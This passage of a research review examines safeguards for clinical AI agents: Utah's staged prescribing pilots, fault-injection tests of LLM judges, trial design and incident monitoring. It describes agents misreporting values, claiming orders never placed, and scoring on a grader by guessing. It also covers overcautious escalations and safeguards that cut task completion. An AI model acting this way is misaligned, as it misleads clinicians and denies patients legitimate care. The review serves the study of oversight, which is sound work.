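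Handovers between clinicians provide a useful benchmark for handovers from an agent. For example, if clinicians miss 20% of open duties after taking over from an agent, a hospital needs to know whether they miss 5% or 25% after taking over from a colleague. Liu and Liu argue that the case for letting the agent continue is incomplete without tests showing that clinicians can take over safely, but they report no such tests.

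### Objections to the proposal

The scheme is untested. Liu and Liu say that nobody has validated recovery margin as a clinical measure, and that the warfarin sequence is neither a validated protocol nor evidence of benefit. They also expect the scheme to add little when an agent does a short task and a clinician reviews the result at the end.

If the agent hands over cases early, some handovers will be unnecessary. Suppose a clinic has 100 postponed warfarin tests, and 10 patients would miss the deadline without help. Three days before the deadline, 50 tests are unconfirmed, including those 10. At 20 minutes each, handing over all 50 would take staff almost 17 hours, although only 10 patients need help. Waiting until one day before the deadline would reduce the handovers to 20, but may leave too little time to help the patients who need it.

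Clinicians who receive too many unnecessary handovers may start renewing the agent's authority without reading the case. Liu and Liu recommend that a hospital with too few reviewers delegate less to the agent or hire more reviewers instead of switching off important triggers. That protects patients but reduces the time the agent saves.

The scheme also requires someone who can take over. A patient who attends several unconnected clinics may have no clinician who feels responsible for the warfarin test. The supervisor software can detect this gap and keep the agent from making it worse, but it cannot accept clinical responsibility.

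A simpler safeguard might work just as well. A clinic could catch the missed warfarin test with a daily list of overdue and unbooked tests, without measuring three kinds of reserve. The fairest trial would therefore compare the full scheme with a good reminder system, because almost any supervision would look useful compared with an unsupervised agent.

Liu and Liu make two falsifiable predictions. The first is that low recovery margin will predict late escalation, persistence with an unsafe plan or difficult takeovers better than illness severity and the agent's task performance do. The second is that their scheme will reduce these problems more than established safeguards, without unacceptable workload or unnecessary escalation. They say that if large enough studies do not find these effects, researchers should reconsider the framework or its implementation.

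A single threshold is hard to apply to patients with different access to care. Postponing a test by two days may be safe for someone who lives near a laboratory and an emergency department, but dangerous for someone three hours from either. A uniform rule would expose the second patient to more risk, while a stricter rule for that patient could deny them a useful service that others receive. Liu and Liu suggest basing permissions on the actual capacity for rescue, not on demographic proxies. They also suggest comparing a restriction with the care the patient would realistically get instead, and improving access to rescue where possible.

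### Staged authority in Utah

No deployed agent is known to use the full scheme, but several pilots in Utah give AI systems authority in stages. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules while a company tests its product. Doctronic's system, which went live in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

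The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for Doctronic's AI system. The parties signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. It must send the case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription or signs of a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review.

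The table compares Doctronic's phases with those of Nolla Health, an acne treatment pilot that the state announced in October 2026. Details of the acne pilot come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for 250 patients | Two physicians review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
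| Second phase | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review every prescription afterwards |
| Final phase | Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% of cases |
| Requirement to advance | Benchmarks with no stated pass marks | At least 95% agreement with physicians, and no missed case that required immediate escalation |

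Doctronic's contract lists measures such as physician agreement but does not specify what result would be good enough. In a letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit.

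TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five-month results. The system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, about 65 would be renewals for which a physician wanted more information, and 87 would be unnecessary escalations. In the second phase, those 65 prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a physician looked at them. Many might be harmless, and a prompt review could still correct mistakes. But 91% agreement would fall short of Nolla Health's 95% requirement, if both pilots measure agreement in the same way. Agreement is also a limited measure of safety here, because the physicians relied on information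 the system had gathered and might not notice a missing fact.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was concerned about missing information, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Such access could increase the epistemic reserve. For example, Doctronic's list of 192 drugs includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and a laboratory result is better evidence than a patient's memory of having had a test. The list also includes the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin.

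In the final phase, the sample may be too small to catch rare errors quickly. If 5 of 1,000 monthly renewals were unsafe, a random 5% sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 41% chance. Nolla Health's requirement of no missed escalations has a similar weakness. If only ten patients needed immediate escalation and the system caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

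The newer pilots also limit which drugs an agent has authority over. August AI, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Outside evaluators will assess the programme.

Utah has already narrowed Doctronic's authority at least once. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language account of Associated Press reporting, says that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, were removed from its approved list after safety complaints. The contract has no rule for returning to an earlier phase if results worsen, but the state can impose further safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

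These phases apply to the whole programme, not to individual patients as a reauthorization boundary does. A patient whose kidneys were failing could therefore get less physician oversight in the final phase than in the first, unless the system recognised the problem and escalated it. The closest rule in Doctronic's contract limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, with the number left to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

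## Testing whether the safeguards work

A safeguard can work in a simulation and still fail on a ward, for example because clinicians ignore its warnings. Researchers therefore need several kinds of study, from tests with planted errors to trials that follow patients. The table applies each kind to a check that should stop the potassium agent from using an outdated result.

| Study | Comparison | Main outcome | Main way it misleads |
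|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | The same runs with and without a planted error | Share of planted errors caught and of sound runs blocked | Researchers choose the errors, so the results do not show how often real ones occur |
| Replay of past records | The agent with and without the check on old cases | Unsafe proposals | The patient's course cannot respond to the agent |
| Silent running | The agent's hidden proposals and the care clinicians gave at the time | Unsafe proposals, missing data and late results | Clinicians never see the output, so they cannot ignore it or trust it too much |
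| Supervised early use | Care before and after the hospital adds the check | Errors that clinicians find, workload and delay | Other things change at the same time, and clinicians miss some errors |
| Controlled trial | Randomly assigned clinicians or patients with and without the check | Harm to patients | Serious harm is so rare that the trial can miss a real difference |

A replay can also compare the agent's choices with those of the original clinicians, which the ClinTraj audit did not do. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compares a model's offline advice with what clinicians prescribed for the same admissions. A disagreement does not show which choice was wrong, so someone still has to judge both.

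### Planting errors to test automated judges

Many studies use a language model, called a judge, to assess whether an agent acted safely. Ghafouri tested how well such judges detect errors, using tasks from the simulated record system MedAgentBench.

Two open models each attempted 315 tasks twice. A run counted as sound only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri used a scripted run where no suitable one existed, so 56 of the 193 sound runs did not come from an agent. Software then copied the sound runs and put one error into each copy, producing 416 faulty runs that covered eight types of error.

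Six open models judged the sound and faulty versions separately. The main measure is

discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty version flagged − pairs with only the sound version flagged) / all pairs

A perfect judge would score 1, while one that flagged every run would score 0 despite catching every error. For judges instructed to examine each step, the table shows how the average score depended on what they could see.

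| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not tell the versions apart, even with a more general instruction, which led them to flag 56% of sound runs. Seeing the record system's replies helped most with misreported values, raising discrimination by 0.64, because without them a judge has nothing to compare the reported number with.

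Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18. This may be because the reasoning makes a false value look better supported. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge wrongly called a run safe, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run.

Ghafouri also compared the two fixed-rule methods with a majority vote of the judges, given the full run. The percentages are the shares of planted errors each method caught.

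| Planted error | Faulty runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
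| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it compares answers and orders with a reference and does not require the agent to have looked at the laboratory result first. An agent could therefore score well by guessing that a patient needed potassium.

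The rule checker, which had access to the full record, and the judges' majority vote together caught 97% of the errors. For every type except misreported values, one of the two methods caught all the errors, so the ones both missed were all misreported values. Together they must have missed roughly a fifth of that type.

Using more judges helped less than using a different method. Combining all six raised discrimination only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

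These detection rates apply to single errors in short tasks. The checker's perfect scores partly reflect the test's design, because the checker's rules cover several of the faults that Ghafouri planted. The grader's weakness mattered less often in the agents' unaltered runs. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the grader passed. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had not looked up the result that justified this.

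### False alarms when errors are rare

Individual judges with access to the full run wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of sound runs. The judge gpt-oss-120b caught the most errors (96%) but flagged 14% of sound runs, while its smaller version caught 71% of errors and flagged 1% of sound runs.

As with pre-action checks, a smaller share of warnings is correct when errors are rarer. Ghafouri estimates that 63% of the best judge's warnings would identify a real fault if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% would if 1% were faulty. For gpt-oss-120b, the published rates imply that about 6% of warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty. In 1,000 runs, it would catch nearly all ten faulty ones but also flag about 139 sound ones.

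The study gives no false-alarm rate for the combination that caught 97% of errors. The sound runs could not show the checker's false alarms, because Ghafouri had selected only runs that passed it. A hospital would need to test the combination on new runs and have clinicians decide which were sound.

### When judges and clinicians disagree

Unlike planted errors, most clinical decisions have no known answer. In the ClinTraj audit, Chen and colleagues compared a judge's ratings with reference ratings from their clinicians. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

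The kappa of 0.21, combined with the flagging rates given earlier (50.0% for the judge and 23.5% for the clinicians), implies that in 100 decisions, both would flag about 17, the judge alone 33 and the clinicians alone six or seven. The judge therefore missed more than a quarter of the decisions that clinicians considered unsafe, so it was not simply stricter than they were. When the judge rated potential harm as severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71% of the time.

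An LLM judge can do better on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge came close to physicians in evaluating answers to patients' questions about surgery, but warns that judges may be less reliable on questions of safety. Judges may also have difficulty detecting omissions. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges noticed added or altered content in clinical notes but did little better than chance at noticing missing content.

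The weighted correction that Chen and colleagues applied to their judge's rates also matters when researchers compare two versions of an agent, because a safeguard may change which errors the judge detects. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a safeguard and 1,000 with it, and the judge flags 300 and 200 respectively, an apparent one-third reduction. Clinicians then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs from each group.

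| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge flagged | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged runs that clinicians found unsafe | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Unflagged runs that clinicians found unsafe | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Corrected number of unsafe runs | 300 × 0.40 + 700 × 0.05 = 155 | 200 × 0.55 + 800 × 0.05 = 150 |

After correction, the safeguard has almost no apparent effect. It mostly removed runs that the judge rated unsafe but clinicians considered safe. Even after clinicians have read 400 runs, the estimate is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

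*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that the safety benefit of a prompting method depended on which judge measured it. Researchers should therefore choose the judge before seeing the results, and give clinicians' ratings more weight than the judge's when the two disagree.

### Running silently, then under supervision

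In a silent trial, a fixed version of an AI system processes live patient data, but clinicians do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials in pathology, explains that silent trials can reveal missing data and results that arrive too late to act on. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that correlates with the outcome that matters to patients. For the potassium agent, this could be the share of draft orders that used an outdated result.

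Agents are harder to run silently than systems that make a single prediction. If the hospital blocks the agent's orders, the agent may find its potassium order missing from the record and draft another. A private copy of the record could store the agent's orders, but the next blood test would still reflect the treatment the physician chose. As the run continues, it resembles less and less what would have happened if the agent had been in charge.

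Silent running can show how often a check would block an action, but not how clinicians would respond. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that retrospective tests may miss alert fatigue, automation bias and delays. Silent running can measure delays, but fatigue and bias appear only once people use the system.

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe early use of Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into notes and structured chart entries. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. They analysed 107 comments from clinicians over three months. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

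These percentages do not show that Hyperscribe made fewer errors per consultation. If clinicians submitted eight error reports and two compliments one month, and eight error reports and 12 compliments the next, the share of error reports would fall from 80% to 40% even if the number of errors stayed the same. Clinicians may also stop reporting a problem they have grown used to. A hospital can avoid both problems by having reviewers check a random sample of notes each month and report the number of errors per 100 consultations.

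The comments did identify faults that a general accuracy score could have missed. In one note, Hyperscribe attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The company changed its instructions for recognising speakers and switched to different transcription software. Such complaints then became much less common.

### How many runs a study needs

A test with no severe errors can still leave a substantial risk. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without one, the upper 95% limit on its true error rate, *p*, comes from

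(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a limit of about 1%. On a ward with 40 runs a day, a 1% rate would mean 146 severe errors a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a severe error. Repeating ten invented cases 300 times would not be enough, because the agent might fail on an eleventh.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% two-sided significance level, the number in each group is approximately

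*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the error rate without the safeguard and *p*₂ is the rate with it. In the Charité simulation, high-severity errors fell from 19.4% to 13.2% with both layers of checks. A trial would need about 550 independent runs in each group to detect a fall of this size. For reductions of about a third, the table shows how this number grows as errors become rarer.

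| Error rate without and with the safeguard | Independent runs per group | Runs per group with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% and 13.2% | 550 | 830 |
| 5.0% and 3.4% | 2,460 | 3,690 |
| 0.3% and 0.2% | 39,100 | 58,600 |

The last column allows for runs that resemble each other because the same clinician supervised them. This design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than runs from different clinicians. The 1.5 comes from the randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, which planned for about 90 patients per clinician and so implied a *ρ* of about 0.006. Decisions to accept or reject an agent's proposals may depend much more on the individual clinician. With a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect would be 5.45, and the 550 runs would become about 3,000.

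Researchers can use fewer cases in a simulation by testing each one with and without the safeguard, as at Charité, because differences between cases cancel out. A hospital cannot treat the same patient both ways, so it usually needs separate groups of patients.

### Separating the effects of several safeguards

A hospital may use a rule checker, a model checker and a clinician's signature at once. If errors fall, it needs to know which safeguards helped, partly because each has downsides. The usual method is to remove one safeguard at a time and measure what gets worse. When Nasarian and colleagues did this with their system for answering patients' questions, removing some components reduced the share of acceptable answers to as little as 39%. They report that incomplete versions tended to restrict answers too much without correcting the errors, so the unacceptable answers were not necessarily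 all dangerous.

Removing one safeguard at a time can make two useful safeguards look almost worthless if they catch the same errors. The table gives invented error rates for each combination of two checks.

| | No model checker | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 20% | 14% |
| Rules | 14% | 13% |

Removing either check alone from the full system raises the error rate from 13% to 14%, but removing both raises it to 20%.

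A factorial design tests all four combinations. The average effect of the rules is then

[(14 − 20) + (13 − 14)] / 2 = −3.5 percentage points

The rules reduce errors by 6 percentage points on their own but by only 1 point when the model checker is already running. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of the rules depends on the model checker, is therefore (13 − 14) − (14 − 20) = 5 points. The hospital could reasonably keep only the cheaper check, unless the additional errors prevented by using both include very serious ones.

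The Charité simulation tested three of the four combinations of rules and model checker, leaving out the model checker without rules. It could therefore show what the model checker added to the rules, but not what it would achieve alone.

With four safeguards, each turned on or off, a full factorial design has 16 combinations. Every run contributes to the estimate of each safeguard's average effect, so 16 combinations do not require 16 times as many runs. Detecting an interaction as large as an average effect takes about four times as many runs as detecting the average effect itself. Researchers can limit the design to safeguards they expect to overlap and test the others separately.

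Randomizing individual runs does not suit some safeguards. A physician who sees detailed warnings for half of the agent's drafts may become more suspicious of the other half, so the study should randomize by clinician or ward. Takeover tests require interruptions and a clinician's time. Audit logs mainly help after an error, so a study of them should measure how often investigators find the cause.

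Researchers must also keep the underlying model the same. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, and the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and data formats, all scored 83% to 84%. The improvement came with the fifth, which used newer models from the company's suppliers. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have credited the company's engineering with a gain that probably came mostly from the newer models.

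### Costs to report

An agent that does nothing makes no dangerous changes, so a study of safeguards should report lost work along with prevented errors. MedGuard eliminated one model's forbidden changes in some tests while sharply reducing the number of tasks it completed. Four costs are particularly important:

- **Unnecessary blocks.** The study should give their number per 100 runs as well as the share of blocks that were justified, because that share falls when the agent improves.
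- **Clinician time.** If a check prevents 60 errors in 1,000 runs but makes clinicians review 300 acceptable actions for five minutes each, the unnecessary reviews take 25 hours, or 25 minutes per error prevented.
- **Delay.** An average can hide long waits. One stage of Hyperscribe took a median of 5.9 seconds, but 5% of the time it took more than 16.3 seconds. For the potassium agent, the time until a patient receives a needed dose matters more than the software's speed.
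- **Lost task completion.** The study should count tasks that the agent abandoned, handed over or finished incorrectly. In Hyperscribe's tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note met an error, and automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. That figure counts notes produced, not notes that were correct.

Evaluation also takes time and money. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the scoring criteria for Hyperscribe, including training time. Running and scoring all seven versions cost about $25,000 in computing. The criteria can be reused, but treatment plans were difficult to score, and some clinicians found the criteria too generic for those plans. A hospital that wanted to test the potassium agent might therefore need its own criteria for doses and follow-up.

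### Trials with patients

The Kenyan trial is one of the few to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, non-physicians who diagnose and treat patients, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis.

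Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, perhaps because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without.

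Clinical officers with the tool did write better notes. Reviewers were more likely to consider their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate (odds ratios of about 1.7 for both). The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about $0.04 per patient. Better notes may eventually help patients, but the trial shows why researchers should not assume that they will.

The trial was too small to show much about rare harm. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it died or were hospitalised, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in the rate of such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

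Agweyu and colleagues compared the whole tool with no tool, so they did not test its colour-coded alerts separately from its advice. That would have required a third group that received the same advice without the colours. The tool was also not an agent that placed orders.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised study of Google's AMIE, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists overseeing it caught most of these, and together they and AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the trial did not directly test AMIE alone, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from oversight. Neither this study nor the Kenyan trial separately tested recalibration thresholds, tool-output validation, audit logs or override routes. The traffic-light rating experiment described earlier did isolate one aid to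 clinicians' judgement, but it used written cases.

Reviews find the same shortage of patient data. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a search in which 19 of 4,609 records on clinical language models were randomised trials. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, which also covers older kinds of AI, five of 11 studies reported patient outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects on clinical decisions and patients as still uncertain.

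### Reporting guidance

Several checklists help readers see what a study did. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of clinical trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI and a checklist for trials that randomise groups. DECIDE-AI applies to early use with patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, it suits systems that change during deployment, form part of clinicians' work and need safety monitoring. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, so it would apply to the agent's risk score.

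A simulation cannot satisfy every item on the checklist. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* marks random assignment, workflow integration and patient outcomes as not applicable because the study was a computational benchmark. A hospital can use the checklist to see what remains untested.

Researchers often leave out required information even when a checklist exists. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* examined 19 prospective studies, including eight randomised trials, and found that none fully met the TRIPOD+AI checklist. A study of an agent's safeguards should also report the version of each model and tool, the acceptance threshold, the number of retries allowed and the reasons for each block. Without these details, another hospital could not tell whether it was using the same safeguard.

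### Watching for incidents after launch

Even a large trial can miss rare harm, so hospitals need to keep looking for it after launch. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its existing form for reporting safety events. When someone uses the flag, a clinician from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the cause, severity and potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt.

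Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. If a pharmacist catches an order based on another patient's potassium result, the hospital can fix the fault before anyone receives the drug. Duke Health's dashboards separate harm, mitigated harm and near misses, and adjust the counts so that staff can compare tools and locations.

Even adjusted counts depend on how often people report problems. Suppose reports rise from 4 to 12 per 10,000 runs in the month after a hospital adds an AI flag. The agent may have become more dangerous, or staff may have started reporting events they used to ignore. A random audit of runs can help distinguish the two because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

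The hospital should decide in advance what will make it pause the agent. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before launch and preparing a substitute workflow so care can continue while the tool is off. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. Researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. A hospital could let a similar group read the agent's logs and stop the agent.

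Some harms are too rare for one hospital to recognise. If an agent seriously injured one patient in every 10,000 runs, a ward with 40 runs a day would have one or two cases a year, and staff might treat them as unrelated. Fifty such wards would have about 73 cases a year in total. Joyce and colleagues therefore suggest shared registries, and point to one from the American College of Radiology that already collects results from certain AI tools and reports back to each hospital. A registry for agents would also need to record the versions of the model and its tools, because a single update may cause the same fault at every hospital.
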